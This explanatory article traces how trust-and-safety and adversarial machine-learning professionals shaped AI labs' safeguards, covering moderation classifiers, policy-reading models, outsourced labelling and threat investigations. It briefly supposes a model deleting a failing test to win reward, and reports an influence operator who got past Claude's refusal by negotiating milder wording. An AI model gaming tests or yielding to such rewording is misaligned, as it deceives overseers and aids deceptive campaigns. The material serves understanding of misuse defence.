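# Trust-and-safety staff and adversarial machine learning researchers in AI labs' safeguards teams

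## The two professions and their basic terms

Trust and safety is the work of writing rules against harmful use of internet companies' services, detecting breaches and acting on them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs or data deliberately chosen to make a learned system fail, and of defences against them. Trust and safety grew up inside companies such as Facebook and Twitter, while adversarial machine learning developed mostly in university departments and corporate research groups. From 2022 on, developers of AI chat models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, hired from both fields to staff the teams that prevent misuse of their models. These teams run the developer's safeguards: usage rules, training that teaches the model to refuse, classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories, here usually allowed and forbidden), monitoring and account bans.

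Biographies can show that people from the two fields joined the labs, but it is harder to establish whether they changed what the labs worked on. Showing that a practice was brought from either field requires separate evidence, such as a policy, a paper's author list, a job advertisement or the person's own statement. Recognising that evidence requires knowing what the two fields did beforehand.

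### How trust and safety teams work

By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety, according to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*. The employees came from law, social science, engineering, law enforcement and other fields. The field got a professional body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), after a 2018 conference on content moderation in Santa Clara, according to TSPA's *What We Do*. Deleting posts is the best-known part of the work, but TSPA also includes people who tackle fraud, process requests from law enforcement and build the automation. Platforms have since cut many trust-and-safety jobs.

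The working cycle begins with a rule, which platforms often write in two versions. Users see short community standards in plain language, while reviewers get enforcement guidelines, a much longer internal document with decision trees and awkward cases. TSPA's *Policy Development* uses the example of "no nudity", which leaves unclear whether body paint counts as clothing or a marble statue counts as nude. A ban on bare female nipples also covers photographs of breastfeeding. An exemption for breastfeeding allows fetish images of adults, and if the exemption is only for "a human child", the team has to write down how reviewers should judge a child's age. TSPA calls the breastfeeding photograph a false positive of the rule itself, since a reviewer who applied the rule perfectly would still remove it. Dave Willner, later OpenAI's head of trust and safety, wrote the first version of the TSPA curriculum's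 chapter on creating and enforcing policy with three others.

Next the team needs labelled examples. Trained moderators give the most reliable labels because they know the policy. User reports are less reliable because users often misread the rules, and some report innocent people to harass them. Engineers then train a classifier on the labels. The classifier typically gives each new item a score between 0 and 1, and the team decides what happens at each level. In an example from TSPA, the system automatically removes anything above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer.

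Three measures describe how well such a filter does:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate the rule.
- Recall is the share of violating items that the filter flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags.

A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and in its machine learning course Google advises choosing between them by how much harm each kind of error does. On a large platform, one fault can cause many errors at once. In March 2021 a fault in Twitter's automation suspended people for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis". Classifiers also become less accurate over time, because slang changes and because users alter images slightly or change the speed of a soundtrack to get past a filter. The TSPA chapter on automation has a passage on adversarial examples, so the trust-and-safety profession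 knew of the central finding of adversarial machine learning, though it treated it as one problem among many.

Human reviewers decide on the items that the classifier cannot settle. Managers re-check a sample of these decisions for errors and sometimes give the same item to two reviewers, since frequent disagreement may point to a vague rule. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* describes continuous coaching and separate teams for severe harms such as child sexual exploitation. After a decision, the team may add a warning label, reduce the item's visibility, remove it or suspend the account. Teams treat some mistakes as worse than others. When someone faces imminent physical harm, TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* accepts several wrongful removals for every dangerous item missed.

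Users can then appeal. The share of decisions that appeals reverse is hard to interpret, because a high share may come from careless moderation or from an appeals process that works well, and a low share may mean only that users have stopped appealing.

Finally, the company publishes a report. Removal counts are easy to produce but not very informative, because they rise both when abuse increases and when enforcement improves. Facebook therefore came to prefer prevalence, the share of all views, messages or users in which a given kind of harm appears. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Staff draw a random sample of content views and label how many showed content that broke the rules. A post with a million views is therefore a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Facebook (2021) called prevalence "the most important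 metric" because its proactive detection rate, by then over 97%, could not show what the company had missed. Prevalence is expensive to measure because reviewers must label large samples of mostly harmless content, and rarer harms require larger samples.

Prevalence also depends on the people who do the labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15–0.16% of views, down from 0.19–0.20%. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, but Meta said changes in reviewer training and workflow had altered how staff labelled the samples. Under "enforcement precision", the same report says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in a quarter. Precision usually means the share of removed items that were removed correctly, whereas Meta's figure divides wrongful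 removals by all items produced, so a share just under 0.1% would still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. Platforms rarely report precision in the usual sense, or recall, as the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out, although independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked for both in 2019.

Shulruff and Menking (2026) give the best recent account of the people who run this cycle in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. They analysed interviews with 47 current or former professionals, mostly at manager or director level. Nearly two-thirds were women, and almost three-quarters had ten or more years in the field. Of the 27 who mentioned their studies, eight had studied political science, six social work or psychology, and five computer science. Thirteen of the 47 had once been content moderators.

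Their recurring complaint was that they answered for harms on the platform but had limited autonomy. Other departments controlled the product, the engineers and the budget, and colleagues often saw them as a cost or as the people who block launches. One interviewee recalled the Islamic State execution videos of around 2014 and 2015, which users re-uploaded as fast as his team could take them down. Even a thousand more reviewers would not have helped, so he had to go to the engineering team for a matching tool. Interviewees added that outsourcing, automation and regulatory compliance had left them even less room for judgment.

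The sample is limited because Shulruff and Menking recruited at events and through personal referrals. The interviews also ended in July 2024, too early to show how generative AI has changed the job. Most interviewees said they were motivated by protecting users, but Graham Denyer Willis, who interviewed 64 such professionals for a 2023 study, concluded that they mainly protect their companies. Interviewees are not the best sources on their own motives, but they are more credible about their lack of authority. That lack matters for the moves to AI labs, because someone who arrives with good practices and no control over the product may have little effect.

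### How attack researchers work

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered the photograph with a computed pattern that changed no pixel by more than about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look identical to a person. The image classifier labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to HdM Stuttgart's *Adversarial machine learning and its dangers*.

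Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the failure as the result of many small changes adding up. A simple linear model multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If every pixel shifts by a tiny amount *ε* in the direction that increases the sum, and the weights have average size *m*, the sum rises by *εmn*. Each pixel's change is too small to see, but an image has so many pixels that the total can be large. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem. The altered images often also fooled other models with different designs and training data. Training on altered images cut one digit-reading network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Aleksander Madry's group at MIT later developed this remedy into min-max training.

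Many researchers proposed other defences, most of which soon failed, and the field's main contribution to other fields may be the rules it drew up for testing them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) begins with the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. An attacker trying to get past a malware filter wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no interest in the opposite error. For an image classifier, the threat model might limit how much the attacker can change each pixel. Without such a statement, nobody can refute the claim that a defence works, because its inventor can always reply that a successful attack was outside the defence's scope.

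The threat model should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and it allows only secrets that a defender can easily replace, such as a key. Platforms, by contrast, usually kept their enforcement guidelines confidential, partly because malicious users would exploit the details. Both approaches are reasonable in their settings, since a platform can quickly rewrite a leaked rule and ban the person who exploited it, while a published defence has to withstand attacks without those remedies.

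The adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to beat, follows from that assumption. Testing a new defence against last year's attacks proves little, since their inventors tuned them to last year's defences. Some defences only hid the signal that standard attacks follow and left the underlying errors in place, a failure that researchers call gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, demonstrated attacks on seven published defences. They also held that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

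The main score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that succeed. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to count an input as lost if any of the attacks they tried works on it. If three attacks each beat a defence on a different tenth of the images, the success rate is 30%, whereas averaging over the attacks would give 10%. The count is this strict because attackers look for rare failures, which random testing can easily miss. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion cases.

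The field's weakness was a lack of realism. Carlini and colleagues concede that an attacker who may only make tiny changes to pixels is a "highly limited" model of real threats, and that few criminals have a financial reason to make a self-driving car misread a road sign. They still defend studying such attacks because a system that fails under these artificial limits will almost certainly fail under looser ones. This is a fair argument about robustness, but it leaves open who would attack, how often and with what harm, which are the questions a trust and safety team starts from.

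### What a chat model adds

A lab that opens a chat model to the public has to keep the model from helping people commit fraud or build weapons, stop spammers and propagandists from opening accounts in bulk, and protect users who are children or in distress. It must also avoid over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests by a model or its filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly all forbidden requests. Labs look for jailbreaks before release by red-teaming, which means having people or programs try to make the system misbehave. Much of this resembles platform work, except that a harmful answer may reach only the user who asked for it, who has no wish to complain, whereas a harmful post has an audience that can report it.

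All of this concerns misuse, which is harm done by a person using a model. Misalignment is harm from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A user who talks a model into writing a phishing email has misused it. A model that deletes a failing test because its training rewarded passing scores is misaligned, even if no user meant harm. AI safety research had long concentrated on misalignment. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) dealt with accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Misuse and misalignment can overlap, since a jailbreak is misuse that succeeds because training did not produce quite the behaviour the developer wanted.

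Some people in AI safety already counted attack research as part of their field before the labs began hiring for safeguards. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) called the subject "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on in the short term. Dan Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) listed robustness with monitoring and alignment among four open safety problems. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on risks from advanced AI, recommended $1,430,000 over three years for Madry's research at MIT on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and gave the same purpose for a $330,000 grant to Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University. Catherine Olsson, who investigated both grants, had also commented on a draft of the 2019 evaluation guide. Some of the attack researchers who later joined AI labs therefore came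 from a field that safety funders had already supported, which makes a robustness project at a lab weaker evidence that the lab had brought in something new to AI safety. The TSPA and Facebook documents on moderation show no comparable tie to AI safety research.

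## OpenAI's first trust and safety team, 2021 to 2023

Dave Willner learned trust and safety at Facebook, where he started in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords and then joined the original team of moderators, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. His wife, Charlotte, had joined the company a year earlier, when the written guidelines were about a page long. Staff summed them up as taking down whatever made you feel bad in your gut, according to The New Yorker's *Why Facebook Can't Fix Itself*. Willner, one of twelve full-time moderators, remembered the guidelines as "just a bunch of examples".

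He went on to write Facebook's first systematic content policies and build the team that maintains them. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE* why large platforms need such detailed policies. Frontline reviewers make many of the decisions, and companies mostly forbid them to use discretion because hundreds or thousands of people have to reach the same answer. Policy teams therefore aim for "black and white codes" that leave little to personal judgment.

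Willner left Facebook in 2013. From 2015 he built the community policy team at Airbnb, where he also took on quality and training for the trust team. He left Airbnb in 2021 and began consulting for OpenAI. In February 2022 he became its head of trust and safety, according to NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023), and he was the first person to hold the post.

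### Before and after ChatGPT

In early 2022 the public mostly used OpenAI's language models through other companies' products. OpenAI had a content policy for what those products generated and needed ways to enforce it. It was also about to release an image generator, DALL-E 2. *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, from the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who do trust and safety work on platforms, describes a DALL-E launch day when someone had to moderate the generator immediately to stop it producing pictures of penises. OpenAI also paid an outside firm to scan DALL-E's images before users saw them, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*.

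ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave the public direct access to a model. Users tested its limits and posted embarrassing answers on social media. Some found jailbreaks that OpenAI then had to fix. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, the company asked more than 50 outside experts to test it. Most came from trust and safety or cybersecurity, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down* reports that Willner also took a significant part in public discussions about regulating AI.

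Dave Willner stepped down as OpenAI's head of trust and safety in July 2023, saying he could not combine the job with raising young children. DailyAI's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety, Dave Willner, steps down* (2023) reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over the team temporarily and that Willner would stay on as an adviser until the end of the year.

### How OpenAI built its moderation classifier

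The best-documented safeguard from this period is a text classifier. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues explain how they built it. Their paper closely follows the platform cycle of rules, labels and scores, and it cites the moderation systems of YouTube and Reddit. This is good evidence that OpenAI adopted platform methods, but it only weakly supports the idea that Willner brought them, since he is neither one of the paper's eight authors nor among the colleagues they thank.

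The team began with a scheme of five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Within the first three, the scheme ranks content by severity. For example, a derogatory stereotype counts as hateful, and a call for violence against the same group falls into a more severe subcategory. The scheme also lists what is allowed, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted for comment, much as a platform's nudity rule might exempt breastfeeding. The classifier gives a separate score for each of the five main categories and the three most severe subcategories, eight in all.

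The team then needed labelled text but found few public examples of self-harm or very graphic violence, so it had GPT-3 write some. For self-harm, it prompted the model using a template filled in with random details, such as the narrator, the time of the event and a word that had to appear. Annotators trained on this material, and the team used it to build the first version of the classifier.

Annotators then labelled real text under written instructions. The researchers met regularly to discuss borderline cases and disagreements between annotators and OpenAI's own auditors, and rewrote the instructions afterwards. They also had to change how they audited the labels, because if only 0.17% of texts are hateful, an annotator who marks everything as harmless will agree with the auditor on hate 99.83% of the time. For each category, they audited ten texts that annotators had labelled as violating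 and ten that the classifier rated as probably violating. They scored the annotators by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

Harmful text was also so rare in OpenAI's traffic that labelling random samples would have wasted most of the effort. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm. The solution was active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. It worked in a loop:

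1. The team drew a large random sample of customers' text, masked personal information and had the latest classifier score it.
2. It selected some texts at random, some with high scores for a category, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. Annotators labelled the selected texts, and the team trained a new classifier on the enlarged set.

To test the method, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds of further labelling. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 production texts and the team chose about 2,000 of them to label. They repeated the experiment with purely random selection. The shares below are from Markov and colleagues, and a text can fall into several categories.

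| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Hateful content with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% |

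At these rates, a round of 2,000 random texts would contain about half a hateful threat on average, while a round of 2,000 actively chosen texts would contain about thirteen. The classifier also improved more in every category with the actively chosen texts.

The team also looked for wrong labels in its training data. It split the data in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. The team flagged texts where the model disagreed with the label, then audited some of them. If more than 30% of the audited texts had wrong labels, annotators relabeled all the flagged texts.

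Some of the classifier's faults came from the mix of examples in its training data. An early version rated the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence because the data mentioned such groups so often in abusive sentences. The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap sometimes with a group of people and sometimes with an object, such as a black blanket. This taught the classifier that neither the insult nor the group was enough on its own to make a sentence hateful. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure summarises precision at every level of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Some bias remained, and the word "gay" could still raise the hate score.

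Public datasets were a poor substitute for OpenAI's production traffic because they consisted largely of short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while customers' prompts were much longer. To make better use of them, the team used domain adversarial training, which penalises a network both for wrong labels and for representing public and production text differently, as judged by a second component that learns to tell them apart. The name does not refer to attackers. With labels for public text only, the method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Labelling 60,000 production texts helped more, raising the score to 0.621 without the method and 0.632 with it.

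The researchers compared their classifier with Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit for moderating online comments. On OpenAI's own public test set, the classifier scored 0.80 for hateful content against Perspective's 0.69, and 0.74 for violence against 0.52. On Jigsaw's data, Perspective scored higher in four of five categories. The classifier also did better on two outside hate speech datasets that it had not been trained on. Each system did best on the rules it had learned, so the scores are weak evidence of whether those rules were good. Only about 5% of the training texts were in a language other than English, and Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the categories best fit American data.

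They knew of the work on adversarial examples and cited Goodfellow's paper. They also found that the classifier handled misspellings badly, and staff red-teamed each new version before release. But all their published scores come from datasets that nobody had adapted to this classifier, so the scores do not measure how often a determined user could get past it, which is the first figure an attack researcher would have asked for.

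OpenAI gave its customers free access to the classifier in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). The classifier's harassment category was not yet ready.

### GPT-4 as moderator

A classifier of this kind learns its rules from thousands of labels, so if the policy changes, people have to relabel the examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) describes a method that works from the written policy itself. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 receives the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choice, look for the ambiguity that led to it, and rewrite the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied.

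Suppose a policy forbids help with theft, and GPT-4 flags a question about getting into one's own locked car. Its explanation may show that the policy never mentioned ownership. A clearer sentence in the policy would fix this and help human reviewers too.

Platforms already used disagreement between two reviewers to spot vague rules. OpenAI replaced one of the reviewers with a model and, by its own estimate, cut policy development from months to hours. Willner is directly linked to this work because Lilian Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone, who wrote it up, thank him in the acknowledgments. They also thank Todor Markov, the lead author of the classifier paper, who had appeared with Willner on Integrity Institute's *GPT4* podcast earlier that year. An acknowledgment doesn't show what Willner contributed, but the method fits his career better than anything else OpenAI published while he was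 there.

OpenAI contrasted the method with Constitutional AI, a technique from its competitor Anthropic that relies mainly on a model's own judgment of what is safe. Under OpenAI's method, the company running the platform sets the rules and the model applies them. For example, a dating site and a children's game could use the same model with opposite rules on flirting.

OpenAI found that GPT-4 moderated content better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones, Semafor reported. OpenAI warned of biases from training and wanted people to keep checking the output. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* called the company "a bit too trusting" of its model. Later tests supported some of this caution. When Chakrabarti and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, a harassment policy, everything it flagged was a violation, but it found only 17% of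 the violations.

### Models that read the policy

Willner continued this line of work after OpenAI. He co-founded Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. CoPE is a small model that takes a written policy and a text and outputs only whether the text violates the policy. Chakrabarti and Willner wanted it to follow the policy's wording and ignore general notions of what looks offensive. They trained it on the same texts under contradictory policies. A slur could violate one policy and be allowed under another, so a model that guessed from the text alone would often be wrong.

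The method works only if the policies are clear, and the team used disagreement to test their clarity too. A person wrote a policy and had another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, reword it without changing the meaning. A labelling tool running on GPT-4 applied both versions to the same texts. Where the labels differed, people reviewed the text and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. The procedure closely resembles OpenAI's from 2023, except that the disagreement was now between labels from two wordings of one policy.

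CoPE has 9 billion parameters, about 1% of the size of the largest models by its makers' estimate, and runs on a single graphics card. It scored an F1 of 91% on hate speech against 87% for GPT-4o, and 73% on harassment against 30%. Both models scored 88% on self-harm. On an outside hate speech test, CoPE tied with the far larger GPT-4o at 84%. Most of the test data came from the team's own labelling process, so the outside test is the fairer comparison. All of the test data was in English, and GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared in December 2025.

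OpenAI had by then released two similar models, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, which anyone can download and which are described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). They take a developer's own policy as input each time they classify a text, and reason about it before answering. They beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on a test with several policies at once, but OpenAI conceded that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets still do better on complex tasks, as Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported. Labelling at scale therefore remained useful where a platform has one stable rule and plenty of examples. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Willner had left OpenAI's staff more than two years before gpt-oss-safeguard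 came out, so any influence he had on it was probably indirect.

OpenAI released these models in partnership with ROOST ("robust open online safety tools"), a nonprofit that started in February 2025 with $27 million from OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and others. Vinay Rao later joined it from Anthropic. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025) reported that trust and safety engineers had complained for years about having to rebuild the same tools at every new employer. ROOST offers tools for detecting child abuse material, classifiers for other harms and consoles for reviewers, but it writes no content rules. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praised gpt-oss-safeguard because organisations can use it without adopting OpenAI's standards.

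### Contract labour

Like the platforms, OpenAI also hired a contractor with workers in a poorer country to label disturbing material. Perrigo (2023) described the work in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a Time report based on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work went into a tool for detecting toxic text that it later built into ChatGPT.

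The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Workers told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70 and that pay could reach $3.74 an hour. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

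Four people are a small sample, but the payslips support what they said about wages. OpenAI's reply shows that it relied on the contractor's word about conditions. Markov and colleagues thank the data workers and say that counsellors vetted annotators before they started, vendors offered mental health support, and anyone could opt out at any point. They do not name the vendors, so it is unclear whether this describes Sama's arrangements.

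Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early because of a project to collect images. In early 2022 it began collecting sexual and violent pictures for OpenAI and delivered 1,400, some of which it had marked as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, that it never wanted such images and that it did not open them. After the cancellation, most of the text labellers moved to work without their $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, and others lost their jobs.

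The link with platforms is unusually direct here. Sama was moderating content for Facebook in Nairobi at the same time, and four employees said that managers blamed the cancellation on an earlier Time exposé of that work. Perrigo also traces OpenAI's use of labelled examples to Facebook. Willner's appointment cannot explain the contracts, because the first texts went to Sama three months before he started, and the link more likely runs through the shared supplier.

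Gillespie and colleagues, four researchers at Microsoft, argue that AI labs risk repeating this history with red-teaming. Red-teamers look for largely the same kinds of harm as platform moderators. Platforms first relied on their own engineers' sense of what was harmful and often underestimated the abuse of women and minorities. Labs have also begun with their own staff, who may be unable to refuse a task or raise concerns publicly but usually have secure jobs. Companies increasingly move the work to outside vendors, where workers have fewer legal protections, worse conditions and less job security. In an early project, for example, Anthropic told several hundred crowdworkers without special training to make its model behave badly.

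Unlike moderators, who see what others have written, red-teamers have to think like a harasser or trafficker and write the request themselves. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. They doubt that offering therapists is enough, because people who fear for their jobs or have targets to meet may not go. When nobody used the on-call therapists at one large public event, the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe, which Gillespie and colleagues think may be a mistake.

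They say the essay is not an empirical study, and they cite little direct research on red-teamers' health. Their own examples also show labs learning from moderation, as when Anthropic consulted trust and safety professionals on how to protect its crowdworkers. Their argument is strongest on outsourcing, because OpenAI's contracts with Sama had already followed the pattern they describe.

The labs usually respond by automating the work. OpenAI promoted GPT-4 as a moderator partly because it would spare people from reading harmful material, and Semafor suggested that the Time report may have influenced the decision. That is possible, but Semafor also dated the capability to about August 2022, five months before the report. Gillespie and colleagues expect people to keep doing some of the work and fear that automation will make those people easier to overlook. CoPE's developers still needed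 human reviewers, but only for texts whose labels differed.

### When the model is the speaker

A platform's rules apply to what other people write. The company can remove a post or leave it up, and the author remains responsible for what it says. With a chat model, the company's own product writes the text, and a list of forbidden categories covers only part of what can go wrong.

Falsehood is the clearest gap. Chakrabarti and colleagues left truthfulness and intent out of their policies because a reviewer cannot judge either from the text alone. That makes sense for a tool that has to label millions of posts consistently, but a chatbot can invent a criminal record for a real person without breaking any of the 2022 classifier's rules, even though the claim may do more damage than an insult. When Willner stepped down, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over harms that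 included false information, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*.

Categories also handle context badly. Markov and colleagues give the example "I will kill you", which their scheme labels as violence although it may be harmless in a novel. A platform can hold such a post for a reviewer, but someone writing a thriller with a chat model immediately gets an unnecessary refusal. A ban also doesn't specify what the model should say instead. A reply to a suicidal user can avoid the graphic descriptions and encouragement that the self-harm category covers and still be a bad reply.

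Intent matters most for deliberate misuse. After talking to Willner and Markov, the Integrity Institute's director concluded that the problem was better understood as bad behaviour and bad actors than as bad text. For example, a criminal can commit fraud with a letter worded identically to one a bank's staff would request to ask customers, as a matter of routine, to confirm their account details.

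## Investigators of influence operations and fraud at OpenAI and Anthropic

Investigators are the trust-and-safety staff who deal with bad actors. A moderator decides whether a message breaks a rule, while an investigator tries to find out who sent it, what other accounts they run and what they want. At AI labs they mostly investigate hacking, fraud and influence operations, which are efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the approach as looking at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

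Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a person in Kenya who had the company's model Claude write tweets in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Such a tweet breaks no content rule, but the instruction to make all 50 look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people was deceptive.

Refusing individual requests also does little to stop a determined customer. Another operator, whom Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company, used Claude to build a platform with about a thousand fake accounts to influence Malaysian politics. When Claude identified one document as political defamation and refused to continue, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building.

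### Two careers

Ben Nimmo reported from the Baltic states for a German news agency, became a NATO press officer in 2011, and began studying influence operations full time after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, according to Zakrzewski's *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*, a Washington Post profile from October 2024. He co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and then became the first director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. Facebook hired him in February 2021 to lead its global threat investigations, and he moved to OpenAI in February 2024.

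About three months later, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, which described operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It rated their impact on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo had published in 2020. This is much better evidence that a hire brought a practice to OpenAI than anything from Willner's time there, because Nimmo created the scale before he joined.

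Jacob Klein worked on strategic threat intelligence at Google, where he designed the company's approach to countering violent extremism. He then built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and now heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography. His team investigates misuse and red-teams Anthropic's safeguards to find new ways around them. The biography lists relevant experience but no method that Klein brought to Anthropic.

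Other investigators came from outside social media companies. Albert Zhang joined OpenAI from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and Dlshad Othman moved into this work from Amazon Web Services in 2026. The teams started small. Zakrzewski reported that in October 2024 only a handful of people worked full time on threat investigations at OpenAI, while Meta had a far larger team.

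### From the first sign to the ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a six-step procedure. The team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, attributes it to someone where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. It then uses the findings to improve classifiers, policies and other safeguards, and shares what it has learned with governments, other investigators and the public.

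Social platforms remove networks in much the same way. In 2024 Meta and OpenAI both acted against Stoic, an Israeli firm. Meta linked 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts to it, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reported that OpenAI saw the firm using AI to write articles and comments and to invent biographies for fake people. Anthropic's usage policy also borrows from platforms by prohibiting "coordinated inauthentic behavior", the term Facebook used when it announced takedowns.

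Anthropic and social media platforms differ mainly in what they can see of an influence operation. A platform usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see the operators choosing targets and drafting material. But Anthropic can't see what happens to the material on its own service after it goes online, and one-to-one chats lack the followers and shares that help a platform connect fake accounts. Investigators at both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore search the public internet for text that matches their models' output.

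In Anthropic's case against LKM Company, a French advertising agency, the operation registered about 70 news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site posed as a local newsroom with invented journalists and had a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories.

Anthropic dates the first signs of coordination to 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The sites shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to a single operator. In every prompt, the operator told Claude to use the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links, so that software could publish the articles automatically. Some articles were new, while others were real journalists' stories that Claude had rewritten, sometimes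 with opposite political slants for different audiences.

Because the politics changed from one audience to the next, Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence to clients. The network's 318 articles about the Congo mostly took the government's side, which suggested a client with a stake in the conflict. Anthropic could not identify the client and found no evidence that a government directed the work. It banned the account and the organisation, built tools to detect the operation's pattern of behaviour, and published technical identifiers that other companies could search for.

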